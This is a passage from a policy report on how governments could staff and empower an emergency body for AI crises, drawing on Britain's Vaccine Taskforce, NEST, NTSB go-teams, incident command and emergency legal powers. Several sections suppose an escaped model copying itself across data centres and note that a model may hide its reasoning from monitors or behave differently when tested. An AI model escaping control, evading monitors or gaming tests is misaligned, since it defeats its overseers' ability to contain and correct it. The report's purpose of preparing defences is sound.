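Real candidates can share a weakness. If there is a 20% chance of a flaw that sinks all seven, and each one's overall chance of success is still 30%, then each must succeed 37.5% of the time when the flaw is absent (0.3 ÷ 0.8). The chance of at least one success is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.625⁷), or about 77%. Twelve candidates would raise it only to just under 80%, and no number could raise it above 80%, because the shared flaw would defeat them all. A buyer facing this risk should look for a candidate that the flaw would not affect.

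The vaccines of 2020 shared possible flaws. Their technologies differed, but every Warp Speed candidate trained the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein. If antibodies against the spike had failed to protect people, the whole American portfolio would have failed. Jones recalls that British advisers also worried about disease enhancement, in which antibodies make an infection worse. This can happen with dengue fever but did not happen with Covid-19.

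The experts' actual estimates were lower than 30%. In April 2020 they told Bingham that a vaccine already in human trials had about a 15% chance of success, and one still in the laboratory 10% at most. With seven independent candidates at 15% each, the chance of at least one success is 68%. With 12 it is 86%, which helps explain why the taskforce first planned for as many as 12. In June the business department was still very uncertain, putting the chance of developing a vaccine, receiving it on schedule and deploying it successfully at between 26% and 77%.

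The spending made sense even at poor odds of success, because the pandemic cost so much more. The British government paid £914 million upfront under the five contracts it had signed by 8 December. The year-end report of the UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) used an official forecast to put the pandemic's cost to the British economy at £20.8 billion a month, so the upfront payments equalled about a day and a third of lost output. A vaccine would not have restored all of that output at once, but if it restored only a tenth, bringing the recovery forward by two weeks would have covered the payments.

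The government took risks beyond the money it committed. Only one of the five contracts promised a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine, while two allowed a partial refund and two none. The government also accepted unlimited liability for claims over side effects in four of the contracts. Because ministers made decisions one at a time, as data came in, the due diligence reports had no common scoring system. The National Audit Office said this made it harder to compare how the taskforce had selected each vaccine.

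### How much the taskforces contributed

The public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic published its findings on vaccines (Module 4) on 16 April 2026. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett counts the vaccines among the pandemic's success stories. She credits the "excellent work" of the temporary taskforces, particularly the Vaccine Taskforce, along with the government's willingness to spend at risk and the medicines regulator's new ways of working with companies. But the first factors she lists are decades of research around the world, Britain's laboratories and trial system, and existing networks such as the UK Vaccine Network. She wants future pandemic plans to include specialist taskforces and at-risk spending, and warns the government to maintain the capability it had in 2019 and 2020.

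The dates support her emphasis on earlier science. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of the release of the virus's sequence and made a first batch for trials 25 days later. Oxford's scientists had a design in just over two weeks. Both teams used technologies developed for other diseases and finished their designs before Vallance sent his message. The taskforces could therefore shorten only the later stages, trials and manufacturing. Public money funded only part of that work. Pfizer financed its own share of the development, and Warp Speed promised to buy the doses.

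Luck mattered too. All seven of the British candidates eventually won approval from the British regulator, although the GSK and Sanofi vaccine did so only in late 2022, after its makers had reworked it. If each had had an independent 15% chance of success, the odds against all seven succeeding would have been nearly 600,000 to one. Either the experts were much too pessimistic or the candidates tended to succeed or fail together, and probably both. The spike protein was an easy target. If it had been a hard one, as the equivalent protein of HIV has been for 40 years, the same taskforce with the same budget might now be considered a waste of money.

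Some features of the British taskforce do seem to have made a difference, most clearly its expertise. When Bingham arrived, she found that people generally expected Britain to back vaccines from Oxford, Imperial College London and Moderna. Her specialists doubted that Moderna could deliver much to Europe before mid-2021, partly because it was reluctant to answer detailed questions about manufacturing, and they refused to commit several hundred million dollars to it. They found Pfizer and BioNTech open and well prepared, and made Britain the first country to agree outline terms with them. Imperial's vaccine never reached a large trial, and Britain's first Moderna doses arrived in April 2021. If the government had bought only the original three vaccines, its vaccination campaign would probably have started with the Oxford vaccine on 4 January, four weeks later than it did. However, this is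 Bingham's account of her own success, and officials might have added Pfizer without her.

Her specialists also worked out how Britain, a small customer, could compete with the United States and the EU, and tried to make it the easiest place to test and manufacture a vaccine. The taskforce helped set up a national register of people willing to join trials, and over 360,000 had signed up by December. The taskforce also paid for factory equipment and training, and involved the medicines regulator in early discussions about timing.

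The evidence that the budget and the approval route mattered is weaker, because it comes mostly from people with a stake in them. Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK, wrote in the taskforce's year-end report that it was "inconceivable" that the taskforce could have secured its vaccines without either. Sykes had reviewed the taskforce at the request of Bingham, who says she wanted protection from critics within government. Still, Elliott probably could not have cleared the Pfizer indemnity in a day by writing to four departments in turn.

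The value of the direct line to the prime minister is harder to judge. Bingham had little contact with him beyond occasional text messages, and the Cabinet Office still demanded status spreadsheets twice a week. His support may have mattered mainly because other departments knew she had it.

Britain's effort to find drugs for Covid-19 offers a rough comparison. A separate taskforce for treatments started work in the health department in May 2020. In closing submissions to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), an advocate for people whom vaccines could not protect contrasted the vaccine programme's "highest possible priority, independence and funding" with a treatment programme that was slower, more bureaucratic and more limited in its results. Hallett takes a kinder view and points to the RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on patients in ordinary hospitals. In the summer of 2020, months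 before any vaccine was ready, its researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap and familiar drug, was an effective treatment. It had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021. A taskforce with a special route to ministers is therefore not the only way to get a quick result.

### The slower start in the European Union

The EU's joint purchasing scheme is the other obvious comparison. In the spring of 2020 France proposed that it, Germany and Britain buy vaccines together. Bingham thought the three countries, with over 200 million people between them, could bargain harder together, but she worried that joint decisions would be slow. On 12 June the European Commission announced a €2.7 billion programme for the whole EU, and the smaller plan lapsed. Britain declined to join the EU scheme, which would have given it no say in which vaccines to buy and required it to abandon its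 own negotiations, including those with AstraZeneca.

Britain was further ahead of the EU in its early work with AstraZeneca than in signing final contracts. Both signed with AstraZeneca in August 2020, and the Commission signed with Pfizer and BioNTech in November, a month after Britain. But Britain already had outline terms with AstraZeneca in April, and the company's chief executive later said that the British supply chain had started three months before the EU's, which gave it more time to fix production problems. In the first quarter of 2021, AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses to the EU, against the 120 million the Commission said it had promised.

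Money may explain part of the gap. The €2.7 billion was about €6 per person in the EU, while Britain's upfront payments to vaccine companies alone were nearly £14 per person. The two sums do not cover quite the same things, but Britain seems to have put more money at risk per person.

EU countries began vaccinating on 27 December, 19 days after Britain, because they waited for the EU's medicines regulator to authorise the Pfizer vaccine for all of them. Purchasing had little to do with this gap. Britain's regulator used a temporary emergency authorisation, which EU law also allowed member states to issue themselves. The Commission also had a harder job than Bingham's team, since it had to keep 27 governments together and prevent the richer ones from outbidding the rest. That partly explains its slower start. Governments that want a joint emergency body for AI would face the same trade-off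 between speed and joint action.

### Which of these conditions an AI crisis would share

The table compares the conditions of 2020 with those of two different jobs, responding to an AI incident and building defences beforehand.

| | Vaccine programme | Responding to an AI incident | Building defences beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A safe and effective vaccine | Possibly unclear until someone finds the cause | The government can fix it in advance |
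| Suppliers | Companies eager to sell | A developer whose own system may be at fault | Companies and universities seeking contracts |
| Time | Months | Hours or days | Months, perhaps years |
| Cost of backing the wrong option | Mostly money | Possibly serious harm | Mostly money |
| Proof that something works | Large clinical trials | The harm stops, if anyone can tell | Tests and exercises |

Responding to an AI incident has little in common with running the vaccine programme. Bingham's appointment took 53 days from Vallance's first message, whereas the faster time budget in the previous section allows 52 hours from the first sign of trouble to effective action. A government that waits for an incident before setting up a taskforce will have one too late to respond effectively.

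The relationship with suppliers would also be different in an AI crisis. Pfizer had a strong incentive to show officials its data, because good data would help sell its vaccine, and when Moderna was less forthcoming, the taskforce could spend most of its money elsewhere. After an AI incident, only the developer may hold the records that explain what happened, and officials cannot get them by buying from another company. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the intrusion for at least four weeks before it told the Australian government. A legal duty to report might have shortened that delay, whereas buying power would not have.

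Responders to an AI crisis also can't safely copy the vaccine buyers by backing several options at once. A failed vaccine wasted money, but independent regulators could keep it from reaching the public. Suppose officials are unsure which of three data centres is running an escaped model. Shutting down all three would improve the odds of stopping it, but would also cut off every hospital and bank that relies on them. No regulator would have checked the order first, and nobody could undo the harm.

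The 24-hour deal with Pfizer is the taskforce's closest parallel to an AI incident. Officials had already estimated the liability and ministers already knew what they might have to sign, so the taskforce met a deadline that someone else had set. An emergency body for AI could also prepare its most likely decisions in advance. To be ready to cut off a data centre, for example, it could draft the legal text of the order, list the services that depend on the site and brief the minister who would have to sign.

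Building defences is much closer to what the vaccine taskforces did. A government could set a dated target, such as being able by the end of 2027 to find and cut off a model running on any large cloud service in the country within two hours. It could pay several teams to develop the tools before knowing whether they will work, hire specialists who know which companies can deliver, and give one panel of ministers the power to approve the spending. The work would take months, and many of the suppliers would want to do it.

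A vaccine buyer needs only one candidate to succeed, whereas containing an AI system may require many measures to succeed together. In the earlier loss-of-control example, 12 indispensable measures with a 90% chance each would all work only 28% of the time. If the government paid for two independent ways of doing each job, each with a 90% chance of working, both would fail only 1% of the time, and the chance of getting all 12 jobs done would rise to 89%. A government with limited money would therefore do better to buy a second method for every job than seven methods for the job that gets the most attention.

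That calculation depends on the two methods failing independently. If both ways of detecting a rogue model rely on reading its written reasoning, a model that hides its reasoning will defeat both. A better pair would be one method that examines the model and another that measures the electricity use and network traffic of the computers it runs on.

The comparison between vaccines and AI defences is weakest on proving that a defence works. In a phase 3 trial, researchers gave tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and counted how many in each group fell ill, and the result stayed useful for many months. Nobody can run such a trial on an escaped AI system. Officials would have to rely on exercises and model tests, but Somani and colleagues warned that models may behave differently when tested. Developers may also release a more capable model before the tests are finished.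 A government that buys AI defences the way Britain bought vaccines should therefore expect to keep testing and replacing them for as long as the models keep improving.

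## Choosing between a standing body, surge capacity and a mix

An AI incident leaves little time to recruit, so a government has to decide how much of its crisis staff to hire beforehand. It can keep a standing body, set up an ad hoc taskforce once a crisis begins, or keep a small permanent core and call up reserves when they are needed.

### The case for each form

A standing body can act in the first hours of a crisis. Its staff already have security clearances, know whom to call at each frontier developer, and have agreed with government lawyers on what they may do. In the Medicare case, a duty officer could have read OpenAI's email on the night it arrived. Between crises, the staff can study near misses and run exercises.

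The risks of a standing body build up over time. People who joined to handle emergencies may leave if none comes, and those who stay may keep following procedures written for older technology. A finance ministry looking for savings may cut the body's budget after a quiet year, when it has little to show for the money. Officials who talk to the same few companies every week may start to see problems as the companies do, which can lead to capture.

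An ad hoc taskforce can attract people who would never take a permanent government job. Catherine Bingham agreed to run Britain's Vaccine Taskforce for six months, but she probably wouldn't have applied for a civil service career. Ministers pay attention during a crisis, and they can design the taskforce around the problem they face. A taskforce also costs nothing in years without a crisis. But it starts late, and its staff may take their skills elsewhere when it closes. In *Westminster Reflections*, the British MP Bernard Jenkin complains that the government has failed to learn from the Vaccine Taskforce, and supports a proposal by Tony Blair and William Hague for a standing pandemic taskforce.

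A mix offers much of a standing body's speed at a lower cost, but it depends on people who mostly do other work. They have to keep up their training, their employers have to release them, and someone has to check regularly that they can still be reached.

### What existed before the vaccine taskforces

Supporters of ad hoc taskforces often cite the vaccine programmes of 2020, but both relied heavily on permanent institutions.

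The British government set up the UK Vaccine Network in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Its scientists, industry experts and officials advised on which vaccines to fund against diseases that might cause epidemics. The programme supported Oxford's work on a vaccine for MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, using the same viral vector that Oxford later used against Covid-19. Britain also had permanent clinical research networks, which paid for research nurses and other trial staff in ordinary hospitals. When the pandemic came, those staff could move from existing studies to Covid-19 trials.

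The US Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006 to fund vaccines and drugs for emergencies when companies saw too little profit in making them. Before the pandemic, BARDA had backed Moderna's work on a Zika vaccine and Janssen's on Ebola. It committed $456 million to Janssen's Covid-19 vaccine in March 2020 and up to $483 million to Moderna's in April, so the government was already paying for two of Operation Warp Speed's six candidates when it announced the programme in May.

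By contrast, Britain's planned national centre for making vaccines quickly was still unfinished when the pandemic began. The taskforce had to find and equip factories during the crisis, which is one reason the first Oxford doses came later than planned.

The taskforces' leadership, budgets and route to ministers were ad hoc, but most of the scientists, trial staff and regulators were already at work. The vaccine record is therefore better evidence for a mix than for waiting until a crisis and starting from nothing. An AI taskforce would have less to build on, because few governments have many people who can investigate a frontier model.

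### The Nuclear Emergency Support Team

In 1974 someone using the name "Captain Midnight" threatened to explode a nuclear bomb in Boston unless the authorities paid $200,000. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories rushed to a nearby airbase, but missed flights and equipment problems kept them from entering the city. The threat was a hoax. According to WGCU's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024), President Gerald Ford was appalled, and within six months the government had created what is now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST). The scientists knew enough about bombs, but nobody had prepared them to leave quickly with working equipment.

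NEST belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Most of its members have other government jobs, as scientists, law enforcement officers or regulators. Its regional teams are usually the first to respond to a radiation emergency. NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024) says these teams have about 305 members in total, with about 25 laboratory staff in each region. A standard team has eight people. A federal official leads it, a captain manages the laboratory staff, a scientist interprets the measurements, and radiation safety specialists do most of the fieldwork.

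A regional team must be ready to leave within two hours of a call during working hours, or four hours at other times. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety tells local responders to expect it four to six hours after notification. A larger team that maps contamination and can work around the clock is ready to respond within six hours, according to the Nevada National Security Sites.

Hruby (2024), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Remarks at Nuclear Emergency Support Team*, said the regional teams deployed nearly every week. In one case, police found a radioactive puddle in a fast-food restaurant's car park, and NEST quickly traced it to someone who had urinated there after a medical scan. NEST also looks for radiation at large public events. In the summer of 2026 it worked in all 11 American host cities of the football World Cup, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). This routine work gives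 members a reason to keep their skills and equipment ready. But as far as the public knows, NEST has never had to disarm a terrorist's nuclear bomb, so its record on small incidents may be a poor guide to how it would handle the worst one.

DOE's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order the department approved in August, explains how the reserve works. Each participating laboratory must choose and train responders as part of its normal work and be reachable at any hour. Managers should recognise service with NEST in performance reviews, so that volunteering does not damage a scientist's career. During an operation, the responders take direction from NEST's director, who can activate the team. As far as possible, they also keep working during a government shutdown.

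This readiness is expensive. DOE requested $321.4 million for NEST's budget line in fiscal year 2027, up from $268.0 million in 2026, according to its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The money also pays for other work, such as training FBI teams to deal with nuclear devices, so dividing it by the number of regional responders would overstate what each one costs. Congress may not provide the increase. A House committee proposed giving NNSA as a whole 17% less than it had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

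### The National Transportation Safety Board's go-teams

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It takes on more than 1,300 domestic cases a year. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 the year before, mostly because of departures and a federal hiring freeze. It costs $145 million a year to run, with about three-quarters of that going on staff.

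The NTSB's own staff respond first, taking turns on a "go-team". The NTSB says members on duty must be reachable 24 hours a day. A senior investigator leads the team, and each of the others covers one subject, such as engines, weather or the crew's behaviour. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002) gave them about two hours to reach the airport after a call. Anyone who lived too far away to go home first had to bring a bag to the office. The agency drew up a new duty list every week. The nearest regional office sent someone ahead to take charge of the site.

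Most of the extra people come from outside the government. Each NTSB specialist leads a working group with members from the airline, the aircraft manufacturer, the unions and the aviation regulator. The manual says a major investigation could involve more than 100 technical specialists from up to a dozen organisations. This lets a small public agency use the knowledge of the engineers who built the aircraft without employing them all.

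An AI body could put a developer's engineers into working groups in the same way, although the engineers would have an interest in protecting their employer. The body could do much of its work remotely, but might still need to send people to the developer's offices if the company would not let sensitive records or a model's weights leave the building.

The NTSB is a good model for only part of the response to an AI crisis. Its investigators usually arrive after the harm has happened, and they cannot ground an airline or order a manufacturer to change its aircraft. NEST is a better model for containment, because its members may have to deal with a device that is still dangerous. An AI body would need people who can do both investigation and containment, possibly at the same time.

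### A reserve of trained officials

A government can also build surge capacity inside its existing departments. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2026) describes the British pandemic inquiry's July 2026 findings on the emergency buying of protective equipment, ventilators and tests. The government and the devolved administrations spent over £42 billion, including about £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and wasted nearly two-thirds of the protective equipment money. Officials had to invent new purchasing systems within days because nobody had tested the existing plans under pressure.

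The inquiry recommended that the British government and each devolved administration set up a pool of officials trained in emergency purchasing and distribution. At least 20% of the staff in each nation's central healthcare purchasing body would have to complete the training and take a refresher course every year. The government has said only that it will consider the recommendations.

The pool would probably be cheap because its members would already have jobs, and if waste were again on the scale of 2020, preventing even a small part of it would pay for a great deal of training. But the pool would cover only healthcare equipment. For AI, a government could train lawyers to draft urgent orders, buyers to rent computing power, and press officers to explain what a model had done. These people could not investigate the model, so the core would still need its own technical staff.

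Technical reservists are harder to find for an AI crisis than for a nuclear emergency. A weapons scientist can usually leave the laboratory for a week. But if AI-assisted attacks hit many organisations at once, a bank's security experts would have to defend the bank, and a developer would need its engineers to investigate its own model. A reserve of these people might be large on paper but mostly unavailable when the government called. Universities, independent testing groups and departments less exposed to the crisis would be safer sources. Some expertise already exists in unexpected places, such as DOE, whose budget request includes keeping nuclear specialists who can assess the weapons knowledge in frontier models.

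The core can be small. An older National Academies list of US federal response teams includes one with six to eight full-time staff and 18 to 20 reserves from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Two to five members had to be ready to leave within two hours, and the full team was due within 12 to 24 hours.

### When a standing core is worth its cost

A simple rule can help a government decide whether to pay for a standing core. Let *S* be the yearly cost of the core, *q* the chance of a crisis in any year, *d* the number of days the core would save compared with starting from nothing, and *D* the loss from each day of delay. On average the core prevents losses of q × d × D a year, so it is worth having if

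q × d × D > S.

Suppose the core costs £50 million a year and would speed up the response to a crisis by ten days, and each day of delay costs £200 million. The core would then prevent £2 billion of losses in a crisis. It breaks even if the yearly chance of a crisis is £50 million ÷ £2 billion, or 2.5%, which is one crisis every 40 years on average.

The government can also use the same rule to help decide how large the core should be, by comparing each option with the next cheapest one. All the figures below are invented, and *D* is still £200 million.

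| Option | Yearly cost | Days saved | Break-even chance compared with nothing | Break-even chance compared with the option above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of trained reserves, no core | £10 million | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Small core with reserves | £50 million | 10 | 2.5% | 4% |
| Large standing body | £150 million | 11 | 6.8% | 50% |

On these figures, a government that expects a 3% chance of crisis each year should keep only the list of reserves. The small core would be better than nothing, but it costs £40 million more than the list and prevents only £30 million more in expected losses. At a 5% chance, the small core is the best choice. The large body makes sense only if the government expects a crisis at least every other year, because it costs an extra £100 million and saves one more day. The result would change if the reserves were slow to arrive or several crises happened at once.

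For AI, the cost is the easiest input to estimate, because it can be compared with the cost of existing bodies. NEST and the NTSB each cost far more than £50 million a year, although they also do a lot of routine work. If an AI core cost £200 million and nothing else changed, the break-even chance would rise to 10%.

The number of days the core saves is partly a guess, but exercises could improve the estimate. An official could time how long a capable but unprepared group takes to reach the right developer, understand the model's logs and draft an order, then compare that with the core's time. Ten days may be too high for a fast incident. If the crisis would be over in two days anyway, the core can save at most two, and the break-even chance rises to 12.5%.

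The chance of a crisis and the daily loss are guesses. No AI incident has yet caused damage on the scale of the example, so there is no record for calculating how often one happens. The daily loss could be almost nothing, as in the Medicare breach, or billions if an attack stopped payments or electricity. For comparison, the pandemic was forecast to cost Britain roughly £690 million a day. If a quicker start could have prevented a tenth of that, a £50 million core that saved ten days would have broken even if the chance of such a crisis was about 7% a year.

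For smaller and more frequent incidents, it helps to use the rule to work out how much a day of disruption must cost for the core to pay for itself. If Britain expected one attack a year like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the core could shorten each by two days, a day of disruption would have to cost more than £25 million.

The rule undervalues the core in two ways. It leaves out the core's work in quiet years, such as exercises and help with minor incidents, and it treats every day of delay as equally harmful, although an AI system that is copying itself may do much more harm on the fifth day than on the first. But the rule also assumes that acting sooner helps, and a core that quickly orders the wrong shutdown could add to the losses.

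### American federal capacity in 2026

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the main American civilian agency for defending government networks and essential services against cyberattacks. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting it from 3,732 positions to 2,649, and Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025) reported it had already shrunk that far. In early 2026 Cybersecurity Dive put the losses at at least 998 people, including 65 whom the government forced to move to other agencies. The acting director at the time insisted CISA had the staff it needed.

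The cuts came as AI was learning to hack. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) traces them largely to President Trump's anger at a former CISA director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. A standing body can therefore lose staff because of a political quarrel even while the threat it handles is growing.

The administration's budget for 2027 proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more posts from CISA. Yet in March 2026 its new acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. Democratic members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the effect of the staff losses (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). They wrote in their letter that the homeland security secretary expected rebuilding to take about 12 months, possibly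 longer, once the Senate had confirmed a permanent director (Rep. Walkinshaw's office, 2026).

Cutting CISA was much quicker than rebuilding it. In September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If they all join, they will replace about a quarter of the people who left, but without the same experience. In October CISA also began a year-long review of its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

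CISA's expertise is in networks. The federal government's main civilian office for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a far smaller unit within the Commerce Department's standards institute. CAISI's staff know more than CISA's about how these models behave, but the government set it up to test models and develop standards, and it would need more people to keep a team on call day and night. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

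An American emergency body could start with a small technical core at CAISI, a duty desk shared with CISA, and reservists from the national laboratories and universities. The reservists would also offer some protection against cuts like those at CISA. If Congress closed the core, its full-time staff would have to find other work, but the reservists would keep their regular jobs and much of their knowledge. A later government could call them back if someone had kept the list and their training was still mostly current.

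## Deciding who is in charge and what they may order

A response team that assembles within two hours can still waste the rest of the day if nobody knows who leads it or what the leader may order. A government can settle both questions before any incident, and other emergency services have shown how.

### One commander and a small span of control

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. City, county, state and federal crews fought the fires side by side, but they used different job titles, radio channels and plans, and often nobody had authority over all the crews. Congress paid for a research programme to fix this, and the fire services developed the Incident Command System.

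Under this system, the first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until a successor has been briefed and formally takes over. At a small fire, the commander does everything. As the fire grows, the commander appoints people to run sections for operations (fighting the fire), planning (tracking it and preparing the next shift's work), logistics and finance. These sections close when the fire shrinks. Each responder answers to only one supervisor. If several agencies have legal responsibility for the fire, their leaders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives and one plan.

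Each supervisor directs three to seven people, ideally five, a number called the span of control. With a span of five at every level, one commander can direct 125 responders through five section heads and 25 team leaders.

The response to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017 shows how a commander with too much to do can miss important steps. One police inspector in a control room took initial command while also handling calls for information and decisions. He activated the plan for a roaming terrorist attack without telling the fire and ambulance services. The first fire crews reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. The public inquiry found that the police had known from earlier exercises that the job could overwhelm one person.

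In an AI incident, the duty officer who answers a developer's call could take command until someone more senior arrives. An operations team would work with the developer to contain the model, while a planning team worked out what the model had done and where it might go next. Some of the developer's engineers may already know this way of working, because Google and other technology companies have adapted the Incident Command System for their own service outages.

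The Incident Command System is popular, but its record is less impressive. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined its use in American disasters and concluded that it works best when responders already know one another and the work is routine for them. An AI incident would bring together intelligence officers, regulators and company engineers who may never have met, to deal with something none of them has seen before. They would need to practise together beforehand for the system to help much.

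### Naming the lead agency in advance

Responsibility for a computer incident is less obvious than for a fire, where crews can usually see whose land is burning. In July 2016 President Barack Obama signed a directive, PPD-41, that divides the federal response to cyber incidents into three jobs and names a lead for each. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the attackers. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps victims protect and repair their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers intelligence. For the most serious incidents, the three form a coordination group, as they did in December 2020 after Russian hackers entered federal networks through software made by SolarWinds.

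PPD-41 remained in force through the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, and CISA's draft national response plan of December 2024 still followed its division of labour. But President Trump ordered a review of federal preparedness policies in March 2025, so anyone relying on the directive should first confirm with the National Security Council that it still applies.

If the Medicare breach had hit an American agency, the FBI would have investigated and CISA would have helped secure the website, but none of the directive's three jobs covers the AI model itself. Somebody would still have to get the developer's records, test the model and decide whether the company could keep running it.

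Several American offices could now claim to be in charge of an AI crisis. Trump has chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force", according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). Clayton oversees the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test the top models and deal with an encryption crisis. The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, CAISI (more recently CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A developer whose model escaped might reasonably call the NSA, the Commerce Department, CISA or the FBI, and each might assume that another was in charge.

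Late appointments cause trouble too. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the homeland security secretary did not name a principal federal official until about 36 hours after the storm came ashore. Even then, the official had no legal authority over the federal coordinators already working in the affected states.

In Britain, the severity of a cyber incident determines who leads the response. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts incidents into six categories. It normally leads the response to a "highly significant" incident, but in a "national cyber emergency" ministers take over through COBR, the government's crisis committee. The NCSC put 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 annual review into the top three categories, according to POST, which advises Parliament on science. An AI body could use the same approach if the categories also covered AI models that cause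 harm without breaching a computer system. The rule should also name a deputy for each decision-maker, because a minister may be unreachable.

### The ladder of powers

A commander may need to demand information, preserve evidence, restrict access to a model, halt its training or order a shutdown. The powers are listed in this order because a mistake with a later one usually does more harm. The table shows who could use each power at the end of 2026.

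| Power | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | FBI and prosecutors, if they suspect a crime; some states, through incident reports | Police, if they suspect a crime; the data protection regulator, within its field | European Commission, from providers of general-purpose models |
| Preserve evidence | Law enforcement, by letter to communications and cloud companies | Police, by seizing it; the data protection regulator, within its field | Judges and prosecutors, in criminal cases |
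| Restrict access to a model | Commerce Department, for some exports | Ministers, through emergency regulations | European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| Halt training | No agency has a power designed for this | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Doubtful |
| Order a shutdown | President, possibly, in war or under threat of war; courts in particular cases | Ministers, through emergency regulations | The Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but probably not switch off internal copies |

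The EU has the strongest power to demand information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents from a developer, appoint independent experts and examine a model through its interface or source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to the records of an agent running on an unreleased model, like the one in the Medicare breach.

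American investigators can use a search warrant or a grand jury subpoena when they suspect a crime, but an AI malfunction may not involve a crime. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require companies, under the Defense Production Act, to report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Incident reports under California's law go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The reports contain the developer's account, but they don't give officials the right to inspect the records behind it.

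Preserving evidence takes little effort and does almost no harm if the suspicion proves false. In the United States, an investigator can send a letter requiring a communications or cloud company to keep specified records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without asking a judge first. This power may not cover a developer's internal test logs. Under EU rules that began to apply on 18 August 2026, judges and prosecutors can order service providers elsewhere in the EU to preserve data for 60 days, or to hand it over within ten days (eight hours in an emergency). These rules apply only to criminal cases. A law for AI incidents could require a developer to save its logs and the exact version of the model whenever the emergency body asks.

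Restricting access means withdrawing a model from some or all of its users. The Commission can tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and can fine one that refuses. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, which suits a compliance dispute better than a fast-spreading incident. The US Commerce Department can require an export licence by writing to a single company, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. It could probably use such a letter to stop a developer from sending a model's weights to certain countries, but US customers would keep their access.

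No American agency has a power designed to halt training, and the Commission probably doesn't have one either, given the EU's exemption for development. Yet halting training may do less damage than cutting off a popular model. Few outsiders depend on a model still in training, and developers regularly save their progress, so a mistaken halt mostly wastes time on expensive computers.

The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president something like a shutdown power. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president can close facilities for wire communication, but no court has decided whether these could include a data centre. An FBI operation in April 2021 is a more practical precedent for dealing with a model spreading through hacked computers. A federal court in Texas let agents remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking each owner first.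 A judge might similarly let agents remove copies of a rogue model.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 could supply every power on the ladder. If an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law would be inadequate or too slow, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. No government has used this part of the Act, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Unless officials draft the AI regulations beforehand, they will have to write them while the model is running. Britain prepared its "War Book", a plan for moving the whole government onto a war footing, well before 1939. Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that the plan would have been impossible without existing emergency powers and earlier editions going back to 1911.

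A shutdown order also works only if the company can carry it out. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A mid-2025 draft of SB 53 called only for developers to disclose whether they had kept that ability, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An emergency body could use these disclosures to learn which orders would be useless, but they would not give a company the ability to shut down its models.

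### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

A government that lacks the power to order something can still ask for it. Robles (2026) reported in September, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, that the White House generally prefers this approach. Its dealings with developers over cryptography are a recent test.

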